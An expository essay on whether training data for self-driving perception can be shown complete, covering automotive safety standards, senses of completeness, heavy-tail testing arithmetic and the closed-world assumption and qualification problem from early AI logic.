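# The open-world argument that training data can never be proven complete

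## What it would mean for training data to be complete

According to the open-world argument, nobody can prove that training data cover every condition a machine-learning system will meet if those conditions cannot be listed in advance. The usual example is a public road, where rare objects, events and combinations of circumstances turn up without any known end, while every dataset is finite. The argument matters most to safety engineers, who have to justify a vehicle's safety before it goes on sale and whose standards now include requirements on data.

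How much the argument rules out depends on what "complete" means and on what would count as showing it. The example here is a pedestrian detector, a neural network that takes in camera images and draws boxes around the people in them. Other software brakes the car when a box lies in its path.

### Examples in place of a specification

An engineer who writes a conventional component, such as a brake-pressure controller, starts from a specification, which states the required output for every input in some range, even though most of those inputs will never be tested. Reviewers check the code against the specification, testers derive their tests from it, and a fault is a departure from it.

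Nobody can write such a document for the detector, because no list of rules picks out all pedestrians and nothing else. Developers therefore collect images, pay people to draw boxes around the pedestrians, and run a training procedure that adjusts the network's parameters until its boxes match the drawn ones. No person has fully specified how the resulting component behaves. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) uses this to distinguish AI-based systems from classic ones. It follows the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines an AI model as something that makes inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge".

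Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) gave an early account of how this affects safety engineering in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the main automotive safety standard. Building on earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues, they pointed out that the standard assumes a full specification of each component, so that engineers can trace the finished code back through its design to the hazards it must avoid. A training set used in place of the specification breaks this assumption because it contains only some of the possible inputs and is "necessarily incomplete". A trained model's success on its training examples is also no evidence about how it handles other inputs, because training makes it correct by construction on those examples, up to the limits of the model and the learning algorithm.

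They proposed relaxing the standard's demand rather than keeping machine learning out of cars, since learning from examples may be the only way to build perception if it has no full specification. Engineers can still write down partial truths, such as that a pedestrian is under nine feet tall, which filters out some false detections. They can also specify what a dataset must contain and use coverage of that specification as a surrogate for completeness. For the most dangerous functions, the paper recommended backups, such as two detectors trained on different data whose disagreement serves as a warning, because more or better data would probably never bring the error rate low enough.

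A year later, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) quantified the loss in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. They assessed the verification and testing methods that the standard recommends, weighting each by how strongly it is recommended. Without a specification, about half of each kind no longer apply, even if engineers can understand how the component works. With a specification but a component they can't understand, 97% of the testing methods still apply, but only about a quarter of the verification methods do. So the opacity of neural networks, which gets most of the attention, mainly makes them hard to inspect. Testing is undermined by the lack of a specification, and the training set is used in place of one.

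Engineers fit the network to the training data and use separate test data to measure how well the finished network does on images it was not fitted to. If a condition is missing from the training data, the detector may be unable to handle it, and the engineers can't find that out if the condition is also missing from the test data.

### Functional safety, safety cases and operating domains

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with harm from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a memory fault that corrupts the camera image. Engineers list the hazards and rate each one by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how well a driver could control it. They then set stricter requirements for hazards with higher ratings.

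A detector can also fail without any malfunction. The camera can work and the software can run as built, yet the network fails to detect a man in a dark coat against a low sun. Engineers treat such failures separately from malfunctions, as problems of "safety of the intended functionality", and most harm from gaps in training data falls into this category.

The documents from this work feed into a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses the common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. For the detector, the top claim might be that the car does not hit pedestrians more often than some agreed rate. Claims about the braking software, the camera and the network would support it, and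 the claim about the network would depend on a claim that its training data were good enough.

The car industry calls the "given operating environment" in that definition the operational design domain, or ODD. It consists of the roads, places, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the makers designed the system. A hands-free driving feature might have an ODD of divided highways with clear lane markings and moderate speeds. Suppose the detector's ODD is the streets of one city at up to 50 km/h, by day and night and in all ordinary weather. Any claim about its data is then relative to those conditions.

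### What the standards require of data

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard that Salay and his co-authors examined, was last revised in 2018 and was not written with machine learning in mind. It sets requirements for specifications, code and tests, so a developer who follows it fully learns little about what a training set should contain.

ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on the safety of the intended functionality, requires developers to look for weaknesses in the function and the conditions that trigger them, set a criterion for the remaining risk, and show by testing that the system meets it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers break that criterion down into targets for classes of scenario, each with required levels of coverage and statistical confidence. Its worked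 case shows that ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 can treat the same event very differently. A car on a road that resembles a motorway and runs beside one wrongly places itself on the motorway and offers hands-off driving where it should not. The ISO 26262 analysis put this error in the lowest class, which needs no safety measures, on the ground that the driver remains responsible. The ISO 21448 analysis used the same ratings for severity and controllability but called for an assessment of the remaining risk, and a breakdown of causes showed how a flaw in learning could produce the error.

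ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, has a chapter on data. It adapts the two older standards to AI components and sets out a life cycle for datasets, from requirements and design through verification and validation to maintenance. Abbaspour and colleagues write that the cycle is meant to find insufficiencies in a dataset that could affect safety and to propose countermeasures, with each safety requirement linked in both directions to the matching data requirement. Such a search can end without anyone having shown that no gaps remain. ISO states in the introduction that AI applications vary too much, and change too fast, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk, and that the document concentrates on principles for building an argument for each project.

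*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) credits the specification with moving the focus of safety work from implementation to data and tooling, but objects that the specification assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Nobody has yet done this for cars that drive themselves part of the time, and without those error rates it is hard to know how good the data need to be.

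The wording may change soon. ISO published the document in December 2024 and already lists it as due for revision. On 7 October 2026, ISO also added a new project to its work programme, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which is to define the vocabulary for a series with the same number as the document.

AMLAS, guidance from the University of York, has no official force, but it is the most explicit of these documents about completeness. Version 1 requires developers to identify measurable features of the operating domain, such as the light at different times of day, and to state how fully their data must cover them. It treats completeness as a separate property from relevance, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from men. Separating completeness from balance is useful here because the data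 would have passed a check that both sexes were present. AMLAS also requires a set of verification data that is gathered to try to break the model and kept hidden from its developers.

### Four senses of "complete"

In the most literal sense, which we call *exhaustive completeness*, a dataset is complete when it contains an example of every condition that could occur in the ODD. The detector's dataset would need to include every kind of person in every posture, costume and light, behind every kind of obstacle, including a stilt-walker in a carnival parade and somebody carrying a mattress on their head. This definition also requires deciding what counts as one condition, since no two images are alike and quantities such as brightness vary continuously.

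The AMLAS requirement suggests a more modest standard, *list completeness*, which means having an example of every combination on an agreed list. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate this with a system that reads road signs. They take 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion (how much of the sign is hidden, in steps from 0 to 70%), which multiply to 16,856 combinations. An auditor can then report that the data contain, say, no 40 mph sign half hidden in light rain early in the morning. Developers have to divide continuous quantities into bins and defend their choice of bins. Adding one more dimension with five values, such as the state of the road surface, would raise the total to 84,280. Hawkins and colleagues concede that the data for most practical systems will not cover every combination. They ask for a record of the missing ones and for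 reasons why these do not undermine safety.

*Probabilistic completeness* depends on how often conditions occur, not on a list of them. A dataset is probabilistically complete when its missing mass, the total probability of all conditions that have not yet appeared in the data, is below some threshold. It can lack countless conditions if their combined probability is low enough.

The last sense is *sufficiency for purpose*, meaning the data are good enough for the system built from them to do its job at an acceptable risk. This depends on more than the data. If a laser scanner stops the car for any solid object in its path, the network doesn't have to be as reliable, and AMLAS allows engineers to take such redundancy into account when they set the network's requirements.

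A dataset can have list completeness and still have a large missing mass. Suppose the detector's developers use the AMLAS bins for time, weather and occlusion and add five kinds of pedestrian: adults, children, wheelchair users, people on crutches and people pushing prams. That makes 1,960 cells. They hire actors and stage twenty photographs for each cell, producing 39,200 images that have list completeness by construction. But nobody in the images carries an umbrella, because umbrellas were not on the list. On a wet afternoon, a good share of the people in the street may be carrying one, so the missing mass could be large.

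A rival team records two million encounters with pedestrians from cars driving around the city, including many with umbrellas. Suppose the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is one in 50,000, below the agreed threshold of one in 10,000. This dataset has probabilistic completeness but would fail the list, because the cars never encountered a wheelchair user in heavy snow before dawn.

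Whether the recorded data are good enough is a separate question. A fleet of 2,000 cars that each pass 500 pedestrians a day has a million encounters daily. If one in 50,000 is of a kind absent from the training set, the fleet meets about twenty of these a day. There may be no harm if the network handles most of them anyway, or if another sensor does. But if they include people lying in the road, and the car drives on, the data were insufficient however small the fraction. This risk is real because dangerous cases tend to be among the rare ones, and Salay and colleagues noted that even a representative training set may hold too few of them. Conversely, a shuttle that moves slowly around a fenced yard and stops for any obstacle might be safe enough with a detector whose training data satisfy neither the list nor the threshold.

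### Proof, confidence and argument

A claim of completeness also needs support, and some kinds of support are stronger than others. A proof leaves no room for error if one accepts its premises. List completeness can be proven because the list is finite and a program can count its items. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives sample requirements that can be checked this way, such as a training and validation set of at least 10,000 images, all annotated. Meeting these requirements doesn't show whether any of the images include a pedestrian at night.

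A claim about probabilities can naturally be supported with statistical confidence. If the second team records another 30,000 encounters and every one is of a kind already in its data, it can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 10,000 future encounters will be of a new kind. That holds only if the recorded encounters are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as future driving. Salay and Czarnecki list drift in that mix among the unsolved problems of learning from examples. However many encounters the team records, a result like this limits how common unseen conditions are but does not show that there are none.

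A safety case normally offers something weaker than either, an argument that gives reasons, cites evidence and admits the remaining doubt. A claim that data is sufficient for its purpose can hardly be supported any other way, since it depends on judgements about the whole vehicle and about how much risk people should bear. Nolte and colleagues, adapting a scheme by Burton and Herd, separate the argument that a dataset is sufficient from the arguments that the developers have adequately defined the range of inputs and the requirements, and that the trained model performs well enough. The first team's staged photographs filled every cell, but the list of inputs was itself faulty, which shows why the definition of inputs needs its own defence.

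Safety engineers relied on arguments of this kind, without proof that they had thought of everything, long before anyone trained a pedestrian detector. Salay and Czarnecki draw from ISO 26262 the principle that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. The safety case has to show that the hazards and safety requirements are "adequately complete". Those engineers had a specification to argue from, but for the detector a set of examples has to serve much of that purpose.

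## The argument that no dataset covers an open world

Several engineers doubt that any set of examples can serve that purpose for a car on public roads. Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, has argued this in talks, papers and essays, and engineers at Bosch, the German car-parts supplier, have made the argument more formally. Their reasoning comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

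1. The conditions that an open world can produce are unboundedly many.
2. Every dataset is finite.
3. A function learned from data carries no guarantee for conditions absent from the data.
4. The absent conditions, taken together, matter for safety.

Therefore nobody can show that the training data are complete, or that a system is safe if the case for its safety depends on complete data.

Premises 1 and 2 imply only that the dataset is missing something. Premises 3 and 4 are needed to show that this gap is a safety problem, because it does no harm if the network handles the missing cases well or if those cases almost never occur.

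Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, sum up most of this argument by saying that "there will always be a gap" between the sampled data and the operational design domain. Their main worry about the gap is a possible heavy tail, meaning that very many rare conditions could together have a probability too large to ignore.

In an earlier Bosch paper, *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019), Poddey, Brade and colleagues extend the argument beyond data. They hold that nobody can fully write down the context a system operates in (their "open context" is what others call an open world), the system's purpose, or the behaviour of the finished machine. The purpose is hard to write down because people can usually tell whether a car behaved well in one particular setting but cannot list all the settings,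 so they express what they want in abstract terms that leave room for interpretation. Even with an unlimited supply of street photographs, engineers would still lack a full statement of what the car should do in each.

### How many conditions there are

Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, tried to list what an autonomous vehicle might encounter, as the start of a public master list for everyone who tests such vehicles. Besides the expected entries, they included street dining, funeral processions, draft animals, endangered species, cargo spills and low-flying aircraft. They called any such list unlikely to be complete. That is good evidence that listing is hard, though it doesn't show that no list could be finished.

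Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, give a reason why no dataset could cover an open world. Anything physically possible can happen, so every division of the world into relevant and irrelevant parts is wrong. Engineers still have to make such a division, because a specification of the operating domain must be finite. Even on a motorway, where the typical objects and their behaviour are well known, a designer may leave out cyclists because the law forbids them there, but a cyclist may still appear.

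This reasoning goes a little too far. A finite description can cover endlessly many things if its terms are broad enough: "any solid object in the lane" includes the cyclist, a sofa and a cow. The number of conditions depends on how finely one describes them. But the broad term is of limited help to a camera network, which has to learn what solid objects look like from pictures, and those vary endlessly. Abrecht and colleagues similarly observe that engineers can describe an intersection by its lanes, lights and road users, but that the possibilities become practically infinite as the description approaches individual pixels. The right level of detail also depends on the machine's sensors. Poddey and colleagues point out that metal structures beside the road may matter a great deal for a car with radar, while heat radiation may not matter at all for a car without a sensor for it.

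Even if the world is finite and engineers describe it with the right attributes, a dataset cannot be exhaustive in practice. Suppose they describe each scene by 20 attributes, such as weather, light, road surface and the clothing of the nearest pedestrian, and allow each attribute only five values. That gives 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible combinations. A billion images, each showing a different combination, would cover about one in 95,000 of them.

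Most of these combinations are harmless, however. For this reason, *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) distinguishes corner cases from edge cases. A corner case is a combination of ordinary conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. It becomes an edge case only if it is rare and affects the system in a new way that needs special design work. If only pairs of values caused trouble, the 20 attributes would give 4,750 pairs to cover. A single image shows 190 pairs at once, so a few hundred well-chosen images would be enough.

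But somebody has to choose the attributes, and the right response to a familiar scene can depend on one that nobody chose. Koopman's example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a 2026 essay, uses only a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any good training set contains. In one scene, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and go. In the other, a road worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The scenes differ in whether the pole is planted in the ground. A high-visibility vest or a construction site would be a clue, but the site may be around the corner. Once an engineer has thought of "fixed or loose" as an attribute, anyone can photograph both cases. Until then, counting combinations of the chosen attributes will not reveal that the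 worker's sign is missing, just as it did not reveal the umbrellas in the staged photographs.

Premise 2 needs little defence. Simulators can produce unlimited images, but Koopman, Kane and Black note that this only saves engineers from waiting for rare events, and that engineers still have to work out which ones to simulate. Recording more ordinary traffic won't fill every gap either, because human drivers avoid some situations altogether. If people habitually slow down on tight curves, the recordings will contain few emergencies at speed on those curves, and an automated car that takes them faster will meet conditions missing from its data. The world also changes after the recording ends. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which are missing from many detection datasets, so a detector would generally classify the rider as a pedestrian.

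### Two worlds with the same rate of surprises

A million missing conditions would not make a car dangerous if their combined probability were negligible. Premise 4 is that it is not negligible, and Koopman uses arithmetic to argue for taking the premise seriously. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a NASA workshop talk, he described two imagined worlds. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, and its developers drive a billion test miles and fix the cause of every surprise they meet.

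| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Miles between surprises before testing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Surprises during a billion test miles | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds that turn up at least once | almost certainly all 100 | about 1,000 |
| Miles between surprises after perfect repairs | almost no surprises left | 1.01 million |

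In the first world, each kind turns up about ten times during the test. If surprises arrive at random, the chance that even one of the hundred kinds never appears is below half a percent, so the repairs remove nearly all the surprises. In the second world, each kind has only a 1% chance of appearing. The developers find and repair about 1,000 kinds and leave 99,000, each of which still occurs once per 100 billion miles. After a billion miles of testing, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles (100 billion divided by 99,000), an improvement of 1%.

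Both tests produce about a thousand surprises, so no one could tell the two worlds apart by counting alone. In the first world the developers see the same hundred problems again and again, while in the second almost every problem is new. Statisticians use this kind of information about repetition to estimate how much remains unseen.

The second world has a heavy tail, and whether real roads resemble it is an empirical question. Koopman was careful about this in 2018. His slide on the real world reads "Heavy Tail Distribution" with a bracketed question mark, and in the abstract of his position paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he wrote only that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. By 2026 he was more confident, writing that companies had spent tens of billions of dollars and realised that there are too many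 edge cases to catch them all. His account of the industry's experience is some evidence for a heavy tail, but it is not a measurement of one. Real traffic presumably mixes both worlds, with some surprises frequent enough to find and repair early and others that take much longer.

The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues more bluntly that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails. Koopman's numbers don't support "cannot", since repairs help in the second world too. The obstacle is the amount of driving needed, about 69 billion test miles to double the distance between surprises. A large fleet that reports its surprises while carrying passengers would cover those miles far sooner than a test programme, but passengers would be on board when the surprises occurred.

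In practice, the problem is worse than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, Koopman, Kane and Black warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that passing a set of tests shows only that a system is free of the faults those tests can find. Second, surprises are not independent, so an average of one per million miles hides the days when many vehicles meet the same one. Halloween costumes, a blizzard or the switch to daylight saving time can confront a whole fleet with the same new situation on the same day, before anyone has time to make a repair.

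Premise 4 can hold even if the missing mass is small, because the missing cases may be severe. Koopman compares rare crashes to lottery jackpots. The odds of winning the top prize in the American Powerball lottery are about one in 292 million, so a record of a million tickets would almost certainly contain no jackpot. Anyone who learned about the lottery only from that record would miss its most important outcome.

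### The curse of rarity

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Henry Liu and Shuo Feng complained that people spoke of a "long-tail challenge" without defining it. In the version that *Nature Communications* published in 2024, they argued that the difficulty comes from the rarity of dangerous events and the great many variables in the environment, and that the shape of the distribution is not essential.

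At each step of training, a computer takes a batch of examples, works out how the network's parameters should change to do better on each one, and averages the results. This average, the estimated gradient, determines the next adjustment. If only one example in a million carries information about danger, most batches contain none, and the average is mostly noise with respect to safety.

Liu and Feng compare two estimates of the gradient. One uses every example in the batch, and the other keeps the contributions of the safety-critical examples and sets the rest to zero. Let *p* be the probability that an example is safety-critical, and define its rarity as *r* = −log₁₀ *p*, so that one in a million has a rarity of 6. Under the theorem's assumptions, both estimates are right on average, but the variance of the first is at least 10ʳ times as large. At a rarity of 6, the first estimate would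 need at least a million times as many examples to match the precision of the second, because variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential. It is exponential in *r*, but because *r* is a logarithm, the factor is 1/*p* in terms of the probability, as in the 2022 version.

The proof assumes that the contributions of ordinary examples cancel out on average, and that the squared size of a contribution does not depend on whether the example is ordinary or critical. Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold strictly, but for a pedestrian detector the two seem to fit different stages of training. The second is most plausible at the start, when the parameters are random, as Liu and Feng note. At that stage, however, the network has yet to learn from ordinary pedestrians, so their contributions will hardly cancel out. These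 contributions fade only once the network has learned to detect ordinary pedestrians. The factor of a million is better read as an illustration of how badly ordinary examples can drown out rare events than as a figure for any actual detector.

Liu and Feng report that ordinary examples in driving often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. The problem also gets harder as cars become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

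All this applies only to events in the data, because a condition with no examples contributes nothing to either estimate. The curse of rarity therefore adds a problem that the four premises leave out. Even if a dataset were complete, with every condition appearing once, the network might still fail to learn the rare ones. The heavy tail still matters, though, to developers who test and repair. In both of Koopman's worlds a surprise comes once per million miles, so if each mile counts as one example, the rarity is 6 in both and the theorem gives the same result. Yet a billion test miles fix one car and hardly improve the other, because the distributions have different shapes.

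### No guarantee away from the data

Premise 3 is the most open to dispute, although it is hard to deny when read literally. Training fits a function to the examples but does not determine what the function does elsewhere. Abrecht and colleagues note that two networks can perform equally well on the training measure and still have completely different weaknesses, none of them obvious. Koopman gives the example of a car trained on data from dry days and wet days. On a damp road after rain, it might treat the surface as fully dry or fully wet, and on a frozen road it may have no basis for responding at all. New combinations of familiar things can also cause errors. In an experiment that Abrecht and colleagues cite, researchers pasted a guitar over a picture of a monkey, and the network then detected a person.

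Even without a guarantee, a network may respond safely to an input unlike any in its training data. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a road sign that requires drivers to stop and resembles nothing the network was trained on. The network may well misread it, but if it mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping, the car still stops. They accept that a network can be right about such inputs, and claim only that a steady supply of them makes errors more likely. Developers can partly measure how much more likely. For example, they could remove every umbrella from a pedestrian detector's training data and then count how many people with umbrellas it misses. A good result would guarantee nothing about people with mattresses or stilts, but it would be evidence that a safety case could use.

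Koopman's table counts only *unsafe* surprises, the ones the car handles badly, and assumes that a repair for one kind does nothing for any other. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds in his second world fall into families of 100, and that training on one member of a family fixes the rest. There are then 1,000 families, each of which turns up about once in a billion miles. After a billion test miles, about 37% of them remain unseen, and the car goes 2.7 million miles between surprises instead of 1.01 million. With families of 1,000, there are only 100 families, each met once per 100 million miles, which makes the second world equivalent to the first. So even on the same roads, whether a billion test miles remove nearly all the unsafe surprises or hardly any can depend on how far learning carries over from one case to similar ones.

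Liu and Feng accept this possibility. One of their three ways to overcome the curse of rarity is better generalization, meaning correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data. They observe that people learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, so a machine that reasoned well might not need examples of everything. They regard large language models and vision-language models as promising, apart from their tendency to produce false information. Koopman is more sceptical. He thinks human drivers understand the world well enough to extrapolate, and are aware enough to slow down when something feels wrong. In his view, machine learning has no common sense and tends to be over-confident in these situations, which is why robotaxi companies employ remote assistants.

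Koopman's definition of an edge case makes the dispute harder to settle. He defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and adds that if a car without an equipment defect makes a mistake, it has by definition met one. Every such mistake then counts as a gap in the data, so no mistake could be evidence against the claim that gaps cause mistakes. A useful test of premise 3 requires deciding what was missing from the data before looking at how the car behaved.

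### Which conclusion follows

Premises 1 and 2 alone make exhaustive completeness unattainable. A finite dataset omits some conditions if their number has no upper bound, and any dataset that people could collect omits some even if there are only 95 trillion. These premises do not yet rule out list completeness, which the staged photographs achieved, or probabilistic completeness, which tolerates omissions that are improbable enough.

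Even if a dataset happened to contain every condition the car will ever meet, no one could prove it. An auditor would have to compare the data with a full list of conditions, and no such list exists. Poddey and colleagues imagine an omniscient observer who knows whether each possible combination of purpose, context and machine is valid. Such an observer could validate a car by checking it against a known boundary, but real engineers have only their own simplified picture of the world. They use that picture both to build the system and to design the tests, so a test can pass because it misses the same things the system does. Poddey and colleagues consider such misleading support worse than having no evidence. Long before the car industry faced this problem, John McCarthy and Raymond Reiter had studied its logical side, which is how to reason from lists that may be incomplete. Koopman, Kane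 and Black are more cautious, saying it is unclear whether anyone can ever show that all edge cases have been found. They add that formal proof might help, but its assumptions could have edge cases of their own.

The claim that safety cannot be shown is much stronger than the claim that training data cannot be proven complete, and the premises support it only for a safety case that depends on complete data. The people who make the argument mostly agree. Poddey and colleagues hold that a system in an open context will never be free of all risk. Their goal is no *unreasonable* risk, with monitors that keep checking the engineers' assumptions after the car is on sale. Abrecht and colleagues observe that unknown scenarios are a problem for every automated driving system, with or without neural networks. For Koopman, the safety question is whether developers can catch enough edge cases for people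 to accept the risk from the rest. He writes that it "was never about catching them all", and he thinks catching enough is easily a decade away, if it can be done at all.

The case for safety can also rest partly on the car's architecture rather than on data. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, proposed separating the complex functions of an automated car from simpler safety functions that engineers can certify by existing methods. Koopman's 2018 talk described these as two subsystems, a "doer" that drives and that nobody has to trust, and a "checker", written as conventional software, that takes over whenever the doer is about to leave a region known to be safe. With this design, the open-world argument no longer applies to much of the car's planning and control. The design helps less with pedestrian detection, because a checker can keep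 the car from driving into a person only if something has detected that person. On a slide that matches each part of the car with a way to validate it, Koopman put three question marks beside machine learning and called perception a uniquely difficult challenge.

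## The closed-world assumption and the qualification problem

Early artificial intelligence researchers tried to give computers knowledge as facts and rules written in logic. They soon had to decide what a program should conclude about anything those facts and rules didn't cover. Their work shows when a program can safely treat its knowledge as complete, and how it should act when it can't.

### When a missing entry means "no"

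The closed-world assumption is the rule that "everything that you don't know to be true may be assumed false", as Reiter summed it up in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977, published as a book chapter in 1978). His survey *On Reasoning by Default* gives the example of a traveller who looks in the timetable for a direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York, finds none, and concludes that there isn't one. The timetable lists only flights that exist, and the traveller infers that unlisted flights don't.

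Reiter illustrated the rule with a small database of four teachers and three students, which records four pairings of a teacher with a student. Two of the teachers teach student B. If someone asks who does *not* teach B, the answer under the open-world assumption, which accepts only what follows from the records, is nobody, because no record rules any teacher out. The closed-world assumption gives the other two teachers. Getting such answers for every student without it would require entering all eight missing pairings as negative facts. An airline that serves 200 airports would need a negative fact for most of the 39,800 ordered pairs of airports, since most have no direct flight.

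The inference is sound only if the database contains every positive fact of the relevant kind. Reiter was explicit that it presumes total knowledge. An airline's timetable comes close to being complete because the airline decides which flights exist and writes the timetable from the same plan. But if the people who compiled it did not know whether Air Canada flew from Vancouver to Chicago, the missing entry would still lead to the conclusion that it did not.

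The assumption can also produce a contradiction. Suppose a database records that either the morning flight or the evening flight will run today, but not which. It can't be derived from the database that the morning flight will run, so the assumption implies that it won't. The same reasoning rules out the evening flight, and the two conclusions together contradict the record. Reiter showed that this can't happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, a restricted kind of statement that never leaves open which of several positive facts is true.

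As with the timetable, the developers of the staged pedestrian photographs wrote the list themselves. But people who record traffic don't decide what will appear on the street, so a condition missing from their recordings may still occur.

### The boat and the potato

John McCarthy, of Stanford University, wanted a program to deduce what to do from common-sense knowledge, but found that rules about actions were very hard to state. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, called this the qualification problem and illustrated it with a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The puzzle includes no explanation of how boats work, so the solver needs a rule from common knowledge, such as that people who propel a boat across a river arrive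 on the other side. That rule is false, since the boat may leak or have no oars. One could add those conditions, but a critic might then demand another, such as that no passing hawk drops a cow turd onto the exhaust stack of a diesel boat.

In his 1980 paper *Circumscription*, McCarthy imagined giving the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to an inventive dunce, who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing the river by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. When the puzzler excludes bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. On hearing the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak, and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

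Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, discusses another standard example, which other researchers credit to McCarthy. People don't check for a potato in the tail pipe before starting a car, although a blocked pipe would stop the engine from starting.

Listing more preconditions doesn't solve the problem, because somebody can always think of another obstacle. Conditions can also change after someone has checked them. Thielscher asks how a driver who has inspected the tail pipe can be sure that nothing blocks it during the walk to the car door. Adding exceptions makes a rule more accurate but also harder to apply. Reiter's example is a rule that birds fly unless they are penguins, ostriches and so on. A program that knows only that Tweety is a bird can't conclude that Tweety flies, because it would first have to prove that Tweety is none of the exceptions.

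Engineers who describe road scenes by lists of attributes face the same difficulty. Adding "fixed or loose pole" to a stop sign's attributes accounts for Koopman's road worker, just as adding "no leak" answers one objection to the boat, but neither addition shows that the list is long enough.

### Concluding what normally holds

Logicians responded by letting a program conclude what normally holds and withdraw the conclusion if an exception appears. A default rule has the form "in the absence of information to the contrary, assume ...". Given only that Tweety is a bird, a program concludes that Tweety flies, and it withdraws that conclusion if it is then given the fact that Tweety is a penguin. *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) treats such conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. In ordinary deduction, adding premises never invalidates a conclusion, because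 whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that contains them. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and they call default reasoning non-monotonic because it lacks it.

McCarthy's version was circumscription. It replaces the list of exceptions with one general condition, that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and then conjectures that nothing does so apart from what the known facts imply. More generally, let *A*(*P*) be the known facts about a property *P*, and let *A*(Φ) be the same facts with another property Φ in place of *P*. The circumscription of *P* is

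*A*(Φ) ∧ ∀*x* (Φ(*x*) → *P*(*x*)) → ∀*x* (*P*(*x*) → Φ(*x*)).

In words, if Φ fits everything known about *P*, and everything with Φ also has *P*, then everything with *P* has Φ. So nothing has *P* unless the facts require it. Suppose the facts are that *a*, *b* and *c* are blocks, and let Φ mean "is *a*, *b* or *c*". Both conditions hold, so these three are the only blocks. If someone adds that *d* is a block, Φ doesn't fit the facts and the conclusion no longer follows. In the same way, a program can conjecture that nothing prevents the boat from crossing, and drop the conjecture when it learns of a leak.

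Circumscription also avoids the contradiction about the two flights. Applied to the record that at least one of them will run, it implies that exactly one will but doesn't determine which.

McCarthy wrote that circumscription seems to be a rule of inference in puzzles, but "in life it is a rule of conjecture". Puzzle solvers accept the convention that nothing relevant exists beyond what the puzzle mentions or common sense implies. Someone who met the six travellers at a real river would treat "there is no bridge" as a hypothesis.

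Assuming as few abnormalities as possible also had a serious flaw, which Lifschitz published in 1987 and Thielscher explains with a potato. Someone puts a potato in the tail pipe of a car and then tries to start the engine. Common sense predicts that the potato goes in and the engine won't start. But a program that only minimizes abnormalities also allows an outcome in which the potato fails to go in and the engine starts. Each outcome contains one abnormality, so counting abnormalities can't rule out the second. Thielscher's *The Qualification Problem* repaired this by taking causes into account. The potato explains why the engine won't start, while nothing explains why the potato wouldn't go in. To use defaults well, a program therefore needs some knowledge of causes as well as a rule for ignoring unlikely exceptions.

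### How far the parallel with training data goes

An image classifier with a fixed list of labels makes a similar assumption about kinds of object. It usually computes a score for each label and scales the scores so that they add up to one. If the labels are car, cyclist and pedestrian and the camera sees a horse, the three scores still add up to one, and the classifier labels the horse as a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, described a related rule for databases, the domain closure assumption, under which the individuals in a database are the only ones that exist. The classifier lists kinds rather than individuals, but in both cases anything new has to be identified with something already listed. Adding a label for "other" helps only partly, because developers have to train the classifier on examples of other things,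 and those examples are also a finite sample.

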